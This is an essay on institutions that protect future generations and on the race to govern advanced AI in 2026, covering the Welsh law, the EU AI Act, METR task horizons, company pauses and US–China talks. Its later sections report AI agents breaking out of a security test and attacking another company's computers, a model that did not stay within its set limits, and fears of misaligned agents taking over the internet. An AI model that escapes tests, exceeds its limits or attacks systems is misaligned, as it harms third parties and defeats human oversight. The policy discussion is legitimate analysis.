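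Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is part of the prime minister's office. It trains civil servants to plan for several possible futures and to look for early signs of unlikely but serious events. Jones and colleagues consider it broadly successful, although some of the praise they cite comes from the head of the centre's own civil service. They doubt that other countries could easily copy it. One party has governed Singapore since before independence, so its ministers can expect to be in office when long projects produce results.

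The United States had a more independent body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies on subjects from health to space. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and an analysis according to which its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, so if it was responsible for even a hundredth of that saving, it saved enough to cover about thirty years of its budget.

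Congress closed the office anyway, after a new Republican majority promised to cut the legislature's own spending. The saving was immediate and easy to describe to voters, but nobody could point to the mistakes Congress would make without the office. A mayor who prevents a flood faces the same difficulty, although here the politicians were cutting advice to themselves.

### Ten years of the Welsh law

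Wales has gone beyond giving advice. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies, including councils and health boards, to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must try to prevent problems, work together and consult the people they serve. A commissioner monitors them and can make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to.

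Wales also offers the best independent evidence, because the Act requires the auditor general to examine how public bodies apply it. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some everyday decisions. Most public bodies had built their objectives into their main strategies. But others had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

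The weakest areas were finance, staffing and the management of buildings and equipment, where a body has to turn its plans into spending. Some health boards' objectives seemed unconnected to their daily work. When the government created four new regional committees, some people the auditors spoke to seemed unaware that the Act applied to the committees, and only two of the four published objectives on time.

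Short-term demands are part of the reason. The number of homeless people in temporary accommodation in Wales, who need housing immediately, rose from 3,577 in August 2020 to 11,203 in January 2025. The auditors asked the Welsh government to make funding more predictable, since public bodies find it hard to invest in prevention when they don't know next year's budget. In 2020 they had also called for a review of the Act, and five years later they complained that the government hadn't acted on this as they had hoped. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, which covers the commissioner's own 2025 report, adds that many of the boards meant to bring local services together lacked resources and weren't working well.

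A committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, reached a similar verdict in March 2026. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), progress had been too slow, and the Act lacked the power to hold public bodies to account. The committee wants the government to reform the Act before the 2030 election. While the committee was taking evidence, the Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Senedd and former counsel general, had warned that the Act risked being a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

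The committee also found that public awareness of the Act was low. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), from the commissioner's office, reports a survey of stakeholders in which 86 per cent had a positive impression of the office and over 80 per cent had a good understanding of the law. But stakeholders are much more likely than other people to know about the commissioner. If few voters have heard of a law, politicians risk little by neglecting it.

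This doesn't prove that the Act has failed, because the auditors studied how public bodies applied it, and we can't tell from that what those bodies would have done without it. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that would have cost over £1 billion. The commissioner had opposed the road, but ministers also objected to the price, so even in this well-known case it is unclear whether the Act made a difference.

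### What happened to the powerful ones

One obvious remedy for ignored advice is to give the adviser more power. Israel and Hungary both tried this.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could comment on bills in 12 policy areas, propose new ones and, in effect, block bills that harmed future generations. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, the Knesset didn't appoint another. It gave budgetary reasons, but according to Jones and colleagues some members also felt that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

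Hungary's commissioner, appointed in 2008, was an ombudsman who protected citizens' constitutional right to a healthy environment. The office investigated complaints, handled more than 200 substantive cases a year and could demand that damaging activities stop, with police backing. After the Fidesz party won power in 2010, it wrote a new constitution that merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one. The commissioner's office lost most of its powers and much of its budget.

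Jones and colleagues argue that reformers face a dilemma because politicians abolish institutions strong enough to protect the future and tolerate those too weak to do so. They recommend starting with modest institutions and building support for stronger ones. The record fits their view only loosely.

| Body | Power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Advises parliament | Running since 1993 |
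| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advises the civil service | Running since 2009 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Advised Congress | Closed after 23 years |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Advised ministers | Government decided to remove it in 2010 |
| Wales's commissioner | Makes recommendations that carry some legal weight | Running since 2016 |
| Israel's commission | Could in effect block bills | Ended after five years |
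| Hungary's commissioner | Could investigate and take legal action | Lost most of its powers after about four years |

Neither of the powerful bodies lasted long, but neither did two of the four that could only advise. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of power from that of other differences between the countries. Israel's commission was set up with only a five-year mandate. In Hungary the other specialised ombudsmen also lost their separate offices, so the new government may have objected to independent watchdogs in general.

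Central banks and constitutional courts show that powerful unelected bodies can last, but these bodies have living defenders. If a government threatens its central bank's independence, investors may sell the government's bonds the same day, whereas people who haven't been born can't protest when a government closes a commission meant to represent them. Jones and colleagues find that institutions were more likely to endure where campaign groups kept up public support, which suggests that a body for future people needs supporters who are alive now.

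Support for long-term laws can fade even when it starts out strong. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set limits on emissions years in advance and respond to an independent committee that monitors progress. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3, and governments of both main parties kept it. In 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. Parliament can't bind its successors, so such a law makes breaking a promise embarrassing for a government but can't prevent it.

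### Who may speak for people who don't exist?

Some critics object that an official who speaks for future generations has no mandate from them and can't be removed by them, and that living voters haven't agreed to be overruled. This objection has little force against Finland's committee, whose members are elected, or against any body that only gives advice, but it is much stronger against a chamber that could block a budget.

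John and MacAskill reply that a large random sample of citizens resembles the population more closely than most parliaments do, and has no campaign donors to please. Their chamber also couldn't pass anything without the ordinary chamber's consent, and a constitution would protect the rights of people now alive. This reply addresses the fear of tyranny better than the complaint about accountability, because voters still couldn't dismiss members whose judgement they disliked. Jones and colleagues considered a similar proposal by the philosopher Rupert Read for randomly chosen "guardians" with a veto over new laws. They rejected it partly because bodies with vetoes had not lasted.

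Another difficulty is that nobody knows what future people will want. They may care less than we do about a particular landscape, or prefer to inherit more money and fewer forests. A representative could easily present personal opinions as theirs. An environmentalist might claim that future people want slower growth, and an economist that they want faster growth, and future people could not contradict either.

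Uncertainty about what future people will want matters less for existential risks than for most other policies, because people with very different tastes all need to be alive and to have a functioning society. Whoever lives in 2150 will almost certainly be glad that nobody released an engineered plague in 2040. We may still not know how to prevent one, or how much people alive today should give up to do so, but any government would face those problems. A narrow mandate to reduce the chance of catastrophe would therefore be easier to defend than a general one to promote the interests of future people.

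Existing institutions for future generations mostly lack a mandate that covers existential risks. Jones and colleagues found that Israel's commission came closest, because the notes to its founding law mentioned harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. The Welsh commissioner deals mainly with health, the environment, culture and the economy. Wales has no control over defence, so even a perfectly implemented Welsh Act would do little about nuclear war.

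### Beyond one country

No national institution can bind other countries, just as the three voters in Hauser's game couldn't limit what the other two players took. A far-sighted government might still press for treaties and pay for research that benefits everyone, as Germany did with solar power. But it couldn't stop a rival from building a dangerous technology, and a chamber that blocked such work at home could lose support if citizens thought it had left them exposed.

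In September 2024, the UN's members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside a broader Pact for the Future. They promised to consider later generations in their policies, use more foresight and cooperate on shared risks. The declaration isn't legally binding and sets no penalties. It took note of a proposal for a special envoy who could speak for future generations but would have no power over governments. The General Assembly is due to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

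In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had suggested a more ambitious change, turning the Trusteeship Council into a forum that would act for future generations. The council had overseen territories on their way to self-government, and that work ended in 1994. The declaration didn't give it the new role. Changing the council's formal role would mean amending the UN Charter, which requires ratification by two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

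Between countries, the nearest thing to Hauser's binding vote is in the Montreal Protocol. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers, provided that most developed and most developing countries voting are in favour. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. In practice members have relied on consensus, but a country that wants to delay knows that the others could outvote it.

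## Can advanced AI be governed in time?

Members of the Montreal Protocol have had time to tighten it repeatedly because ozone depletion takes decades. Advanced AI may leave governments much less time. It also poses a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

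Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised. It could do something about dust, but it couldn't have predicted how much towns and jobs would come to depend on driving. Since such predictions often fail, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose faults they can find quickly and correct cheaply.

The first half of the dilemma fits AI only loosely, because researchers described some of the dangers years before anyone could build the systems. The second half fits better, because slowing AI down costs more money each year as more businesses and investors come to depend on it.

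### Forty months to make a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models during negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, about 40 months after it was proposed, and its requirements take effect in stages.

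METR, a research non-profit in California, offers a way to compare that pace with the technology's. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The figures come mainly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | A leading model | Task horizon |
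|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Legislators still working on the text | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March | At least 16 hours |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for many high-risk uses | Unknown | Unknown |

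From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. At a doubling every four months, the horizon would double ten times in 40 months and become about a thousand times longer, compared with about fifty times longer at the older seven-month rate.

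The date in the last row was originally August 2026, but the EU postponed these duties by 16 months, long enough for four doublings at the four-month rate. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected an error, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. And a system that fails half the time is no use for many jobs, especially those with vaguer goals than a software test. A thousandfold increase in the horizon therefore doesn't make AI a thousand times more dangerous, but it does mean that the technology will probably be different by the time legislators finish a law to govern it.

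A law can allow for this by leaving details to officials. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, California passed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that early policies were "at least a year out of step" with AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that Amodei's earlier plan, to require openness first and add binding rules later, was also too slow. It says there is little reason to expect a strict law in less than a year if a fairly light one took three.

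Governments can act much faster when they already have the power to do so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting foreign access under its export-control powers, apparently because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials could restrict who used a finished model, but they had no similar power to slow down work on the next one.

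### A danger within one presidential term

The imagined danger two years away helped separate impatience from other causes of neglect. Some of the people building AI now forecast such a danger. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be one to two years from building its own successors without human help (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

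President Trump's term runs until January 2029. If Amodei is right, the president, most of Congress and anyone who buys AI shares to hold for three years will experience the consequences of their own choices. Discounting at 5 per cent a year barely reduces the weight of a disaster in 2028, but cuts the weight of one in 2050 to 31 per cent of its full value. Impatience is therefore a poor explanation for ignoring the nearer disaster.

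Rivalry is a better explanation than short-term thinking. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. These employees weren't neglecting the distant future, and many thought the danger was close.

Disbelief in the dangers of AI also explains more of the delay in governing it than impatience does. American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss these dangers, and the Chinese side dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, officials in Washington called it a hoax (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

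The benefits of AI may be near too, so a wish for speed isn't necessarily short-sighted. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered by more than 0.075 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people. This calculation ignores future generations, so even people who don't care about them can accept a delay if they believe the danger is real and that the extra time would reduce it.

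### What if the developers are wrong about the date?

Many forecasters expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

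Their definition required the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could do enormous damage to computer networks long before it met that standard. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But developers have their own reasons to expect rapid success, including the money they hope to raise. Amodei acknowledged in January that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

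People who expect advanced AI around 2050 have a good argument for waiting, because early rules may address the wrong problem. The AI Act's first draft, for example, barely considered the kind of model that now worries legislators most. Impatience would also matter again over 24 years, because even a modest discount rate removes most of the value of a benefit that far away.

Waiting to find out who is right is also risky. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance that the danger is two years away, and a new law takes three years. Waiting for proof then means a one in five chance that the law will come too late. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability avoid much of this problem. If progress is slow, no company reaches the threshold, so the rules impose almost no burden.

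### What the companies held back

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The request fits Collingridge's advice to keep a technology correctable, and people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive could still agree on it.

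Later that month, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company's computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He had opposed calls for a pause in 2023, when he thought researchers could learn little about safety from the weak models of the time. Now he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

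Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that outsiders can check what the companies claim.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

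OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Late that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in tests. OpenAI also put off a stock market listing while it continued its safety work.

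Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost it much of a lead of several months. This counts against the claim that competing developers never hold back unless their rivals do, but it doesn't show that they will hold back for long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if rivals can see it and respond, but outsiders still know little about what happens inside these companies.

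### What pulled the other way

Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and now has to stop only if it has a significant lead over competitors. This is a classic commitment problem, because the promise was meant for a time when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

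Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in a first sale of shares. The company had warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to rivals and reduce its revenue. It can still choose caution as a listed company, but its managers now have public shareholders who may object, and many savers will own a small part of it through index funds. Collingridge thought this kind of dependence would make later control harder.

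Trump meanwhile promised never to "stifle" AI. His administration fears losing its advantage over China. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on each board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. It also sets no limit on speed, as Gan's model assumes.

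### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
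- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

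Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughably short. The Swedish mathematician supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. The total delay would then be:

| Wait after each model | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
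| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

Anthropic's own rule would gain less than three months, while the proposed law would gain between one year and a year and a half. Only the law comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. These totals are probably too high, because developers can use older models while they wait and would have spent some of that time testing anyway.

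A six-week delay is also short given how fast the work is moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as measured on well-specified tasks. At double speed, a company that paused for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it previously made in 92. Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he has promised to extend the delay if safety work goes badly.

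Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blog's author accepts that the schedule did change, because lying in a prospectus is illegal. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which may suggest that investors didn't regard the delay as expensive, but the rise is hard to interpret because funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day.

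Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They proposed limits on how much more capable AI may become than people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

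OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that always gives the correct word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A lower figure means better predictions. But the figure depends on which text a laboratory uses and how it divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can attack a computer network or deceive the people testing it.

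Altman and Brockman wrote that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they had made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They didn't explain who would enforce shared standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Amodei's plan covers both points, but it would take effect only if Congress passed it.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

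David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up 15 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

That calculation assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it does, heavily. Chinese developers train models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. They also copy proven methods and buy training materials a few months later, when they are cheaper. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream.

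To estimate how much this helps, ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is six or seven months, and the think tank attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation.

It takes four doublings to get from equal computing power to 16 times as much, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). This gives a rough idea of what American laboratories would lose by using less of it for AI development:

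| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

American laboratories could therefore give up half their computing power and stay ahead. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because China would gain less by following a country that was only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

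Holding finished models back for longer could mean giving up even less. If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. This policy would protect the American lead best, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities. Companies could still use their private models to build better ones, and this kind of self-improvement is the danger that worries Amodei most.

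The estimates are also uncertain, partly because nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. China is closest to the United States in AI that writes software, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the researcher Nick Brown and his hosts estimate that the United States now has at least a tenfold advantage in chips, but warn that China could approach parity in making AI chips within a decade if it keeps importing advanced equipment. A slowdown would therefore be less risky now than in the 2030s.

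Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter export controls. Versions of the MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The act had passed a House committee by June, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”* (alimcforever, 2026), a newsletter hostile to such controls, reports that negotiators began adding three chip-control bills to the yearly defence bill in November. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

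### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Export controls make cooperation harder. At the 2024 talks, the Chinese delegation quickly turned from AI safety to the controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the talks lapsed after Trump took office.

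AI talks between the US and China resumed in 2026, and after a summit in September both governments announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that on 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

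An incident channel doesn't limit anything. The analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would also need to hear about incidents from its own companies before it could warn the other. Another analyst, Chris McGuire, suggests that the two countries may not manage much more than these modest results for now, because China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up. Still, if Chinese officials doubt that runaway AI is possible, reports of real incidents may persuade them better than American arguments did.

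Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. However, inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can check how a company uses its computers.

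### Cartels and captured regulators

American antitrust law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together. It forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement between laboratories to delay their next models could look like a cartel even if their motive was safety. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

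Altman replied in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or a new law before working on safety. That is true if a company pauses on its own or publishes safety methods for others to copy. But a company that acts alone has no assurance that its rivals will follow. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would bind those rivals too, and it would avoid the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

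Critics suspect that such a law would mainly protect the companies that helped write it, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear for this purpose. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the company's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly.

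Honest executives can still favour rules that suit their own company, so asking whom the rules would burden is more useful than asking whether the executives are sincere. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leader most. But auditors and resident evaluators cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they would be a heavier burden for a new challenger.

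Critics gained some evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei clearly opposes such an override. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

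A different worry is that the rules would be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He also writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, even the easiest of Amodei's three steps has proved difficult in its first few months.

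### Do frightening incidents change policy?

Governments seem to have responded faster to alarm than to argument. Sullivan had unsuccessfully urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials changed their minds in spring 2026 because Mythos's skill at breaking into computer systems worried both governments. Within five months, they had agreed on an incident channel. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use it is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

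The July incident also changed what companies did, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Amodei said faster progress was an equally important reason he changed his mind, and the executives' agreement in September came just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Elections were also approaching, and politicians may have been responding to voters who were already wary of AI.

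These warnings did far less harm than Hurricane Katrina or COVID. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal, which makes the incident easy to dismiss. Yet within months it had helped bring about pauses at OpenAI and a commitment to outside evaluators at two rival companies. By early December Congress had still not passed a law to regulate the most capable models, and companies and governments had responded only with steps they could take or reverse without a vote.
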